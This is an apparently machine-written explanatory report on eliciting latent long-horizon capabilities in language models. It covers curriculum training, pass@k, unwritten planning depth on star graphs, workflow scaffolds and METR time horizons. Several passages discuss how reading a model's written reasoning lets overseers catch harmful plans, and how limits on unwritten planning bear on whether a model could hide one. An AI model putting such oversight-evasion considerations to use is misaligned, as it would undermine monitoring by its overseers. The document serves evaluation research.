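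An evaluator who had fine-tuned this model only on five-link chains would have seen no improvement on them and could easily have reported that the model was unable to solve them. But the same training raised accuracy on two-link chains from 35 to 43 percent, a sign that the model was learning something, and she could have quickly checked her training logs to see how few attempts succeeded. If almost no attempts earned a reward, a flat score after training is hardly evidence about the model's ability.

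The remedy is to build a series of shorter versions of the task that gradually get longer. For the billing migration, these could be moving one table, then two tables that depend on each other, then a whole module. The series needn't include many long tasks, which are the expensive ones. In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-link chains and added more single problems. The model reached 16.1 percent at four links instead of 16.6, using about a quarter more training text.

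For tasks with no natural short version, the evaluator could supply a few worked solutions instead. Cai and colleagues did this for maths problems. In each of three rounds, they used about 20 solutions from a stronger model, for problems at the edge of what the model being trained could solve. The solutions helped that model make initial progress, and reinforcement learning produced the rest of the improvement.

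After the curriculum, the model in *h1* still failed nine out of ten five-link chains. Its horizon length, measured at a 50 percent success rate, went from one link to two. A curriculum can prove that an earlier estimate was too low, but the new estimate may also be too low.

### Did the curriculum teach the ability or reveal it?

The curriculum may have taught the model to solve long chains of problems instead of drawing out an ability it already had. Motwani and colleagues say their training created new capabilities.

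Their main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *q* on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries. The idea is that training that only makes existing solutions more frequent should help a lot at *k* = 1 and very little at large *k*, since the original model would eventually find the same solutions.

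Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for ordinary reinforcement learning on maths and code in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better on a single try, but the original models overtook them as *k* grew. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

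Motwani and colleagues ran the same comparison on chains of six, seven and eight links, longer than any used in training. The model trained on single problems soon levelled off with the original model, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The curriculum model stayed well ahead even at 128 tries.

So the curriculum did more than ordinary training does. But it may not have taught a new skill, because a modest gain in reliability can produce the same result on long chains. Suppose a model gets each link right half the time. It completes an eight-link chain in about 0.4 percent of attempts, and its pass@128 is about 39 percent. If its reliability rises to 70 percent per link, its pass@128 is above 99 percent, even though it has learned no new kind of step. Large-*k* tests are good at distinguishing a model that rarely solves a single problem from one that never does. They are much less informative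 on chains, because a model that rarely gets each link right will practically never complete the whole chain.

The original model solved a third of the two-link chains, so it could already carry an answer forward some of the time. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly works with abilities a model already has. In its experiments, copies of a small model first learned to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the copies that knew both methods had learned when to use each and scored at least 95 percent. Copies that knew only one method got better at the puzzles suited to it, but none invented the other, and they stalled at about 50 to 60 percent overall.

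The curriculum also had broader effects than we would expect if the model had only learned the chain format. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9 to 47.1 percent, while training on single maths problems lowered it to 12.4 percent. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, but the test has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of less than two problems. These results are consistent with the model getting better in general at keeping track of intermediate results, but they don't show whether it learned to do this or only began doing it more consistently.

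Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. For each training example, they take the model's loss (its prediction error, in bits) just before it learns from that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples. They then add up the differences. For example, two models might both start at 3.5 bits per example and end at 0.5. If the first reaches 0.5 after two examples, the total is about 6 bits, and the training probably just drew out something the model already had. If the second improves steadily over a thousand examples, the total is around 1,500 bits, and the training had to supply much more.

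Elicitation can take very little information by this measure. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can elicit a large part of a model's best performance, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports closing up to half of a performance gap by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. The curriculum in *h1* used far more data, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and chains. But the model was trained only on whether its final answer was right, without worked solutions. The measure needs labelled answers, so it can't be applied directly to this kind of training.

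The curriculum probably made a weak ability more reliable, which is somewhere between teaching and eliciting. How much the distinction matters depends on what the evaluator is worried about. If nobody will train the model further, it can't use a skill in deployment that it would need a thousand chains to learn.

The distinction between unlocking a latent ability and teaching a new one matters much less if outsiders can train the model. Elicitation is then meant to bound what people could get out of the model, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats separately from bounding how the model itself will generalise. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability, while teaching a new one is harder and the difficulty is more predictable. But the whole recipe in *h1* needs few resources. The code is public,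 a program can build the chains from existing problems, and the training took about 16,000 attempts by a small model.

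## Path-finding without written reasoning: planning beyond the trained depth

The model in *h1* could write out its reasoning, so it solved a few five-link chains even before training and could learn from those successes. When a model must find a long route without writing anything down, training at the full length can fail completely. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on six-step routes, and neither did better than guessing. After training on five-step routes instead, both models could find routes of up to eight steps.

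Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. Such oversight is much safer if the model can't plan much without writing, so they measured how far ahead it can plan in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers to produce a token.

### Why guessing fails on a star graph

A star graph is a set of numbered nodes joined by links, with several branches of equal length running out from a central node. The model receives the links in random order, plus the numbers of the central node and a target node at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node after the centre on the path to the target.

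Here is a small example with three branches. The centre is node 7 and the target is node 8.

6–3, 9–4, 7–5, 1–8, 2–7, 10–6, 5–1, 3–7, 9–2

Node 7, the centre, has links to 5, 2 and 3, so the answer must be one of those. They look alike from the centre because each has one link inwards and one outwards, the branches are equally long, and the numbering is random. The easiest method is to work backwards from the target, node 8. It is linked only to node 1, which is also linked to node 5, and node 5 is linked to the centre, so the answer is 5.

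This is a three-step graph because the target is three links from the centre. Xu and colleagues left out two-step graphs because a model can solve them with a shortcut, by finding the target in the list and copying the number next to it.

A model that works backwards has no choices to make, because every node leads to only one other. Once a model has found this method, the task is more like the running sum than the billing migration. It tests planning only in the narrow sense of choosing a first move based on a distant goal.

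Guessing among the centre's neighbours succeeds half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. To compare the two, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy into a skill score. With *k* branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Skill is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70 percent is therefore a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten.

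They tested each model on graphs with two, three, four, five and ten branches. A model passed at a given number of steps if, for at least one of these branch counts, guessing would produce a score as high as the model's less than once in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, that means at least 26 right answers, compared with about ten from guessing.

### Training on one length at a time

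Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each combination of path length and number of branches, starting each copy from the same untrained or pretrained model. Training rewarded only the correct first node and gave no credit for tracing part of the route. They began with three-step paths and increased the length until the model failed at every number of branches.

| Model | Training graphs per copy | Longest route learned |
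|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps |

Even three steps was more than earlier work had led people to expect. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced a version of this task in which the model writes the whole route, and the models it tested failed. During training, a model is given the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next one, so it can get every node after the first by following a link outwards. Only the first node requires search, and the shortcut removes most of the signal that would teach the model to search. Xu and colleagues avoided this by asking for only the first node.

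The models mostly either solved a type of graph almost perfectly or stayed at chance. They first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which only gives chance accuracy. Then accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100 percent or never moved, while the model memorised its training graphs. The accuracy curve therefore gives an evaluator little warning, because a run that is about to succeed can look much like one that never will.

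Luck may also have affected the results. At five steps, GPT-4o learned graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but stayed at chance with four. Qwen3-32B learned the five-step graphs with four and five branches but not those with two or three, which have fewer nodes and ought to be easier. With more attempts, some of the limits in the table might have been a step higher.

Every model stayed at chance at six steps. Xu and colleagues report the same for seven and eight steps, although their detailed score table stops at six.

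### Learning at five steps, working at eight

They then took the copy of each model that had mastered the hardest graphs and tested it on longer routes, without further training. The copy of Qwen3-32B trained on five-step graphs beat chance up to eight steps. GPT-4o did so up to four steps beyond its training length, which would be nine, though the abstract gives the limit as eight. Only Qwen2.5-7B, trained on three-step graphs, failed to get beyond its training length.

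An evaluator who fine-tuned GPT-4o only on eight-step routes would see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model can't find such routes. As in *h1*, training on shorter tasks brings out an ability that training only on full-length tasks would miss.

Xu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between discovering a strategy and executing it. Going from five steps to six only requires following one more link, so a model that has learned to work backwards can handle somewhat longer routes. But a model that hasn't found this method gets no signal from a six-step graph that it is close, because a partial route receives no credit. The obstacle is similar to the missing rewards in *h1*, although the training here used correct answers instead of trial and error.

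GPT-4o probably had most of the ability to solve these graphs before it was trained on them. On five-step graphs with two branches, its skill was −0.08 with plain instructions and 1.00 after training on 100 graphs. Once a model knows to name one of the centre's two neighbours, each training answer adds only which neighbour is correct. A hundred answers therefore contain at most 100 bits of information, which is very little for learning a search procedure.

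On longer routes, 95 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were nodes on the correct branch, for example the second node instead of the first. The model had found the right branch but not followed it all the way back to the centre. The scoring rule counts such answers as failures, and several models scored well below guessing. A model with a partly working strategy can therefore score worse than one with no strategy, but an evaluator can detect the partial strategy by reading the wrong answers.

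### What training on mixed lengths adds

Small networks can find much longer routes if their training includes short ones. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network on graphs that required one to 20 steps of look-ahead, with every length equally common. The network was nearly perfect across the whole range. Xu and colleagues cite this result as at least 15 steps and see no conflict with their own findings, because the short routes in the mixture serve the same purpose as the short chains in the *h1* curriculum.

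The network needs a good mixture of training examples. When Saparov and colleagues trained on ordinary random graphs, in which long look-ahead is very rare, the network did badly even at five steps. A network trained on lengths up to 12 could extrapolate to 13 and 14 but no further. Larger graphs were harder to learn, even for networks with more parameters.

The two studies differ in more than their use of mixed lengths. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer in Xu and colleagues' study, and their network could process the list of links in both directions. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

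Another experiment by Xu and colleagues is better evidence, because it used the same small transformer that had failed at four steps. They first trained it to write out the whole route from the target back to the centre. Then they removed the written nodes one at a time, so that the network had to do more of the work internally. With two branches, it eventually found six-step routes perfectly without writing anything. So the network had the capacity for a six-step strategy that training on answers alone hadn't found. But it failed at seven steps, and with three or more branches it reached only three steps with this method.

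Theory also suggests that the four-step limit doesn't come from the design of these networks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with *k* layers can be built to look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead when *k* is at least 3. The distance can double with each layer because the network can join short routes into longer ones. For example, if 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, then 1 leads to 5. For eight layers, the number in Xu and colleagues' small transformer, the formula gives 33 steps. However, this is a theoretical construction for a slightly different network, and Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training can find a search procedure covers only two layers.

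### Whether the ceiling is a real limit

These results could also mean that models are just bad at unwritten planning. The longest route a model could learn directly was three steps for a small transformer with 1.6 million parameters and only five for GPT-4o, which is vastly larger. Size mainly helped models handle more branches. The small transformer couldn't learn three-step graphs with ten branches, while Qwen2.5-7B solved them perfectly. Increasing the small transformer's depth from eight layers to 32 didn't enable it to learn four-step routes, and neither did making it wider.

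OpenAI doesn't let the public fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it by prompting alone, with its hidden reasoning switched off. It passed at five steps with plain instructions, and at seven when the prompt included three solved examples. They describe this as only a modest advance, but GPT-4o passed at just four steps when given solved examples. That three-step gain is larger than the gap between the smallest and largest models in the table.

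The five-step result for GPT-5.4 is also too low. At six steps with plain instructions, its skill scores correspond to about 207 right answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain. GPT-5.4 failed at six steps only because Xu and colleagues judged each number of branches separately, on 100 graphs each, and with ten branches it was one right answer short of the threshold.

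The models' training also differed, which weakens the comparison by size. The small transformer trained on a thousand times as many graphs as GPT-4o, and went through them 500 times instead of ten. Xu and colleagues say that more data didn't get the open models past their limits, and they think it is unlikely to help because scores drop sharply from near-perfect to chance. That is a reasonable guess, but they also say they can't rule out that more data would help GPT-4o.

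There are independent reasons to expect some limit. In a standard transformer, information can get from the last layer back to the first only through a token the model has written. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on how many basic operations a model can do one after another between written tokens. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 11,662 for the largest (27 billion), so 27 times the parameters raises it only about 2.6 times. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that a closely related measure has grown slowly across open models in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

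These bounds are far too loose to explain a failure at four or six steps. If depth had been the obstacle, the extra layers should have helped the small transformer. Depth probably matters more to how many steps a model can plan with a strategy it has already found.

There is fairly good evidence that current models rarely discover long unwritten strategies when they train only on final answers to long problems, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't carry out such strategies.

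### Looking for the plan inside the network

An evaluator could also look for a plan inside the model instead of relying on its answers. The simplest way is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict the model's later words from its internal activity. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes on models while they wrote out their reasoning and found that their internal states generally contained little information about later steps, except on tasks with a very regular pattern.

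Probes are weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could easily predict its later output, though counting takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal, and for some models a probe could predict fairly well which animal was coming. Yet when they replaced the internal activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 percent of the time. For the most part, the probe had found information that the model wasn't using to choose the animal.

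So Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter, causal test. A model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin before it writes "is", but it would have written "is" anyway, so that isn't backward planning.

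In the main test, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and to choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent "accountant". All the models did well on the cases that needed "a", the more common article. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of them right.

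To find the cause, Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. In the accountant example, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and strengthened other features that favour "an". When they switched off planning features like this one, the models did worse on the "an" cases. When they multiplied the features' strength by five in cases that a model had got wrong, the model did much better. Boosting random features didn't help.

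The middle-sized models are the most interesting for an evaluator because they often failed despite having the right features, and boosting those features often fixed the answer. When they failed on "an" cases, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. This is internal evidence of a latent ability that a behavioural test alone would have missed, though it only concerns planning a single word ahead.

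The models showed much less planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen had them finish rhyming couplets while changing their internal features for the rhyme sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then ended its line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is forward planning. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't prepare for it any better than the original words had, so there was little sign of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen note that earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found both kinds of planning in couplets, so the lack of backward planning may be specific to these smaller models.

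Hanna and Ameisen found a little more planning when they intervened on the models' features. In some couplets, they identified features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", and they boosted these while the model was continuing an unrelated children's story. The model sometimes built a phrase to fit the word, such as "She saw a cat in the night", instead of just inserting it. Larger models did this more often, but even for the largest, only about 10 percent of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the text before it. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the models were boosting common phrases that end in the word, which is a very modest kind of planning. Steering also shows only what a model does when its features are altered, and the model may never do the same without intervention.

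Hanna and Ameisen found that planning ability grows with model size, while Xu and colleagues found a limit on planning depth that barely rises with size. Both can be true because larger models can plan one word ahead more reliably without being able to follow a much longer chain of steps. Neither study found planning far ahead. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, even their largest model rarely planned several words ahead.

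### When the model may write

These results measure only planning without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues also trained their models to write the route from the target back to the centre before answering. After only about 20 training updates, the larger models solved 20-step graphs, the longest tested, almost perfectly.

In this comparison, the models could write, but their training also showed them every step of the method, so it doesn't show that they would have discovered the method if they had only been allowed to write. Saparov and colleagues found that written steps made search easier for their small networks to learn, but the networks still struggled with larger graphs.

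But a model that writes its steps down never has to hold the whole route in a single forward pass. After it writes "8, 1", it only has to find the next link. In the billing migration, a model could list the tables, note which modules depend on each one, and check the list before every change. A limit of seven or eight unwritten steps would hardly restrict it, and an inability argument only holds if the model fails even when it can write as much as it likes. The limit matters much more to someone who reads the model's reasoning to catch a harmful plan, because a model that has to write its plan down can't easily hide it.

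Even the limit on unwritten planning may not last. Sheffield and colleagues describe designs that pass internal states from one step to the next without turning them into words, which could greatly increase how much reasoning a model does between written tokens. A ceiling measured on GPT-4o or Qwen3 would be weak evidence about a model built that way.

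## Multi-step workflows: when short training did not carry over

Xu and colleagues' models could find routes several steps longer than the ones they had trained on. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) report a case where this did not happen in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-1.7B until it completed every four-step workflow they gave it. It then completed only 5 of 20 eight-step workflows and none of 20 sixteen-step ones. A developer could cite a result like this in an inability argument, so it matters what the model lacked.

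### The workflows

Each workflow is a chain of operations on small tables, such as sorting rows or changing the numbers in a column. At every step the model gets the tables that exist so far and two candidate operations, written out in full. Only one of them can run, because the other needs a table that doesn't exist yet or repeats finished work. The model copies its choice into a tool call (a structured request to a program), and the program runs the operation. If the choice is wrong, the program leaves the tables unchanged and returns an error. The model may make twice as many calls as there are steps, so it can make 16 mistakes in a 16-step workflow and still finish.

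This involves very little planning, since one of the two options is always the right next step. The model only has to recognise which one is ready to run as the number of finished tables grows.

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each workflow length. Each copy trained on 800 examples that paired a correct intermediate state with the right next call. The examples came from 200 four-step workflows, 100 eight-step workflows or 50 sixteen-step workflows. The table shows the number of workflows completed out of 20.

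| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workflow training | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on four steps | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Trained at the tested length | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The model trained on four-step tasks was closer to succeeding at longer workflows than one would guess from its score. It did lack part of the longer skill, which a modest amount of training on workflows of the target length supplied.

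### Why the short-trained model got stuck

The short-trained model did much worse than guessing on sixteen-step workflows. It completed none, whereas tossing a coin between the two options at every call would get the required 16 right within 32 calls about 57 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues had the model always write its most likely output. After a rejection it saw almost the same prompt, so it probably repeated the same choice until the calls ran out.

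They also tested each choice separately, starting the model from a correct intermediate state every time. In successive blocks of four steps, it chose correctly 79, 60, 49 and 42 times out of 80. Earlier mistakes therefore can't explain the decline. Neither can self-conditioning, since the prompt contained none of the model's earlier answers.

When the prompt showed the contents of only the two newest tables, accuracy fell much less, to 92 percent on average over sixteen-step workflows, but the model still completed only 4 of 20. Using the measured step accuracies and assuming the model never recovers from a mistake, the constant-accuracy formula predicts about 19, 13 and 5 completed workflows at the three lengths. The model completed 19, 13 and 4. With the tables limited in this way, small errors and a failure to try the other option are enough to account for the drop in completed workflows.

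Nie and colleagues also switched off written reasoning and limited each call to 160 tokens. The model might have scored higher if they had allowed reasoning, or some randomness in its choices.

### The same model with a different display

The biggest improvement came from showing the model the contents of fewer tables. In the main experiment, the model had a full view, with the contents of every table made so far. A compact view shows only the contents of the tables needed for the correct next operation and lists the rest by name. With the compact view and no further training, the four-step model completed 20 of 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of 20 sixteen-step ones. On 20 fresh sixteen-step workflows, it again completed none with the full view and 18 with the compact one.

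The compact view reveals part of the answer, though, because the visible tables hint at which operation comes next. To see how much this mattered, Nie and colleagues named the needed tables in both views. The model then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step workflows in the full view and 19 in the compact view. The hint explains some of the improvement, but the other content on display also affected performance.

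Prompt length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Adding eight irrelevant tables to the eight-step workflows more than quadrupled the prompt, yet completions only fell from 8 of 20 to 7. The workflow's own earlier tables may be more confusing than unrelated ones, since the wrong option can refer to them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can take in. Lengthening these workflows adds both steps and text for the model to read.

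The results therefore support only the narrow claim that this copy of the model can't reliably complete sixteen-step workflows when it is shown every table and not allowed to reason in writing. Even under those conditions, 20 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 16 percent. It would be wrong to claim that the model can't complete sixteen steps under any display, or that a model of its size can't learn to do so in the full view. The narrow claim might be enough for a developer who controls the scaffold and lets nobody fine-tune the model. But a customer could get the model to complete these workflows without any training by writing a better scaffold, although that scaffold would have to find the relevant tables.

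### Horizon-matched training as a control

Training at full length worked here, but it had failed on the five-link chains in *h1* and on six-step routes. In those experiments the model learned only from the final answer. Nie and colleagues' examples included the correct call at every step, so the model could learn from every example even if it had never finished a workflow.

An evaluator who can produce correct records of long tasks can therefore use horizon-matched training as a control, training a second copy of the model at the tested length. If the second copy succeeds, the original copy's failure did not come from a fixed limit of the model. If it fails, the result is less informative, as another of Nie and colleagues' experiments shows.

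In this second kind of workflow, both operations can run and the right choice depends on the data. The model has to remove negative rows if the current table has any, and sort the table otherwise. Three copies trained on sixteen-step workflows in the full view got between 49 and 52 of 100 deciding choices right, which is chance level. None completed any of 20 workflows. Three more copies trained on the same workflows but saw only the current table's contents. They got all 100 choices right and completed all 20 workflows. This time the display didn't reveal the answer, because both options used the same table. An evaluator who tried only the full view would have seen the control fail and drawn a false conclusion.

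What the copies learned could also depend on the display. In the original kind of workflow, three copies trained in the compact view on sixteen steps, the same length as the test, completed all 50 test workflows in that view and none in the full view. A horizon-matched control should therefore match the test's display as well as its length, and the evaluator should try more than one display before treating a failure as meaningful.

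Longer training examples can also hurt performance. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that learned to persist too much. On one text-editing task, the agent trained at the longest setting succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, and one trained at half that setting succeeded in 5 of 8. On another task, the longest-trained agent often wrote a working script and then broke it while fixing a minor formatting issue. These results come from tiny samples, but they are a reason to judge the control only on tasks of the length it was trained for.

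### What this says about larger models

The workflow results provide little evidence about whether short training carries over in larger models. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B at all three lengths but tested each copy only at the length it was trained on. The model would also have had little left to learn, since it completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step workflows in the full view without any workflow training. It made at least one rejected call in every run but usually recovered, which the 1.7-billion-parameter model apparently could not do.

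A 27B model trained on 11 short experiments in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of simple science experiments such as melting a substance or growing a plant, completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks, 15 of 30 at medium ones and 5 of 30 at long ones. The drop may not be another failure of short training to carry over, because the long tasks included different kinds of experiment. They also left much less room for error than the short tasks, since their reference solutions took 41 to 100 actions and the model had only 100 calls.

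A copy trained on a mixture of task lengths also completed just 5 of 30 long attempts. On long tasks, its next action matched the reference solution's 81 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the short-trained copy, but this didn't help it finish. So a shortage of long examples probably wasn't the main obstacle.

### A model that had never seen a long task

All the Qwen models had already been pre-trained on a huge collection of text, which may have included long tasks. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training a model from scratch on data they generated themselves. The model had only about 100 million parameters, and they did not vary its size.

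The environment is a crafting game set in alchemy, livestock farming or electronic assembly. Each setting has 200 item categories and 4,000 item names. The model starts with some ingredients, including a few useless ones, and has to make a target item by combining them in the right order. A Star Elixir, for example, needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, which the model must first make from other items. This task is much closer to planning than choosing between two operations is. The prompt doesn't contain the recipes, so the model must have learned them in training. It writes out its reasoning before each action.

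Men and colleagues classed tasks as short (one to five steps), middle (six to eight) or long (nine or more). They gave each model eight tries at 480 tasks of each length and measured the share it solved at least once. A model trained only on short tasks solved 93 percent of the short ones, 0.8 percent of the middle ones and none of the long ones. Knowing the individual recipes was not enough for it to chain them over longer tasks.

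A few longer examples made a large difference. Adding 5 percent of the available middle tasks raised success on middle tasks from 0.8 to 52 percent. The added tasks made up only about 2 percent of the training examples, by the paper's sample counts. Training on all the short and middle tasks still produced only 2.7 percent success on long ones. Adding 5 percent of the long tasks, about 0.9 percent of the examples, raised this to 11 percent, and adding half of the long tasks raised it to 79 percent.

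The model failed just past eight steps even though it had trained on every length up to that point. This counts against Christiano's suggestion that practice at several lengths should help a model go further, although he had in mind training on progressively longer tasks, and this model trained on a mixture of lengths. Longer tasks also tend to start with more ingredients and build up a longer history of actions, so unfamiliar prompts may explain part of the failure.

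The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the overall pattern. Adding those first few long tasks cut average success on middle tasks from 88 to 42 percent for no obvious reason, and adding half of the long tasks brought it back to 88. If individual runs vary that much, they can't establish a precise threshold.

### Checking for long examples in the data

Another of Men and colleagues' models also solved none of the long tasks, in 3,840 attempts, but for a different reason. Its pre-training had included long tasks, mixed with many examples of poor decisions. They then trained it further on short alchemy tasks, with a stronger model scoring every token it wrote. Afterwards it solved 8 percent of the long tasks at least once, including some in the other two settings. When they instead used reinforcement learning on long tasks, with a reward only for the final result, it still solved none.

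Two models that both score zero can therefore have quite different latent abilities, and it helps to know what each one trained on. But Men and colleagues didn't give the short-only model the same further training, which might have raised its score too.

For a commercial model, "trained on short tasks" usually describes only the last stage of training. The billing model from the opening example may have been trained on ten-minute programming tasks at that stage, but its pre-training data could have included thousands of accounts of database migrations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests that even slight exposure matters. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning failed to extend reasoning to rare contexts when the pre-training data contained almost none of them, but worked well once they made up more than 1 percent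 of that data. The experiments varied the context and not the length of the task, so they apply to long tasks only by analogy.

An evaluator who wants to rule out examples from long tasks has to check every stage of training. For each example, she needs to know how many dependent steps the original task had and whether the example shows a state from late in that task. Measuring the example's length isn't enough, because developers often cut long tasks into pieces. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent for extremely long tasks, starting with split records of such tasks. Nie and colleagues' sixteen-step training data consisted entirely of single calls, so a filter for long documents would have missed all of it.

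She should also ask for the number of such examples as well as their share, since 1 percent of a very large collection is a lot of practice. Failed and clumsy attempts count too, because the second crafting model learned something from data full of bad decisions. How closely the examples resemble the test, in both subject and display, also matters. Most developers probably haven't labelled their pre-training data by the length of the task behind each document, so they may be unable to answer these questions.

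## METR's time horizons: how much the scaffold and the scoring matter

In the workflow experiments, a small model's score depended heavily on how the test displayed the tables. Similar effects may affect tests of commercial models on tasks that take people hours, and evaluators usually can't inspect these models' training or produce a second copy trained at full length. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, works under these conditions. It summarises each model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR has used this figure to argue that certain models pose little risk, so it matters how much the figure depends on the test.

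### From task results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The professionals have about five years of experience on average but don't know the particular project. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has to use an estimate instead.

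The model then attempts every task, currently six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty. The curve is simplest to write in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

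odds = (*h* / *t*)^β

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, which is a success rate of 50 percent. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4, so the 80 percent horizon is *h* / 4^(1/β).

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 30 minutes, which gives a β of about 0.82. The same curve predicts success on about 29 percent of eight-hour tasks and 16 percent of 20-hour tasks, so a model may still complete some tasks well beyond its time horizon. These predictions are rough because a curve with two parameters can't fit the shortest and longest tasks separately. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors points out that better results on the hardest tasks can even lower the 80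 percent horizon.

If a model failed only through random slips at a constant rate, its 50 percent horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. The ratio is 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and nearly 11 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These ratios are probably higher because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed might need a skill it lacks, or the test might obstruct it in the same way every time. METR doesn't supply a correct plan to separate planning failures from execution failures, so the time horizon combines the two.

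### How precise the figures are

These are some of METR's estimates on Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks it introduced in January 2026. METR published the first three with the new tasks, and the last comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
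| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so its current values for the first three differ somewhat.

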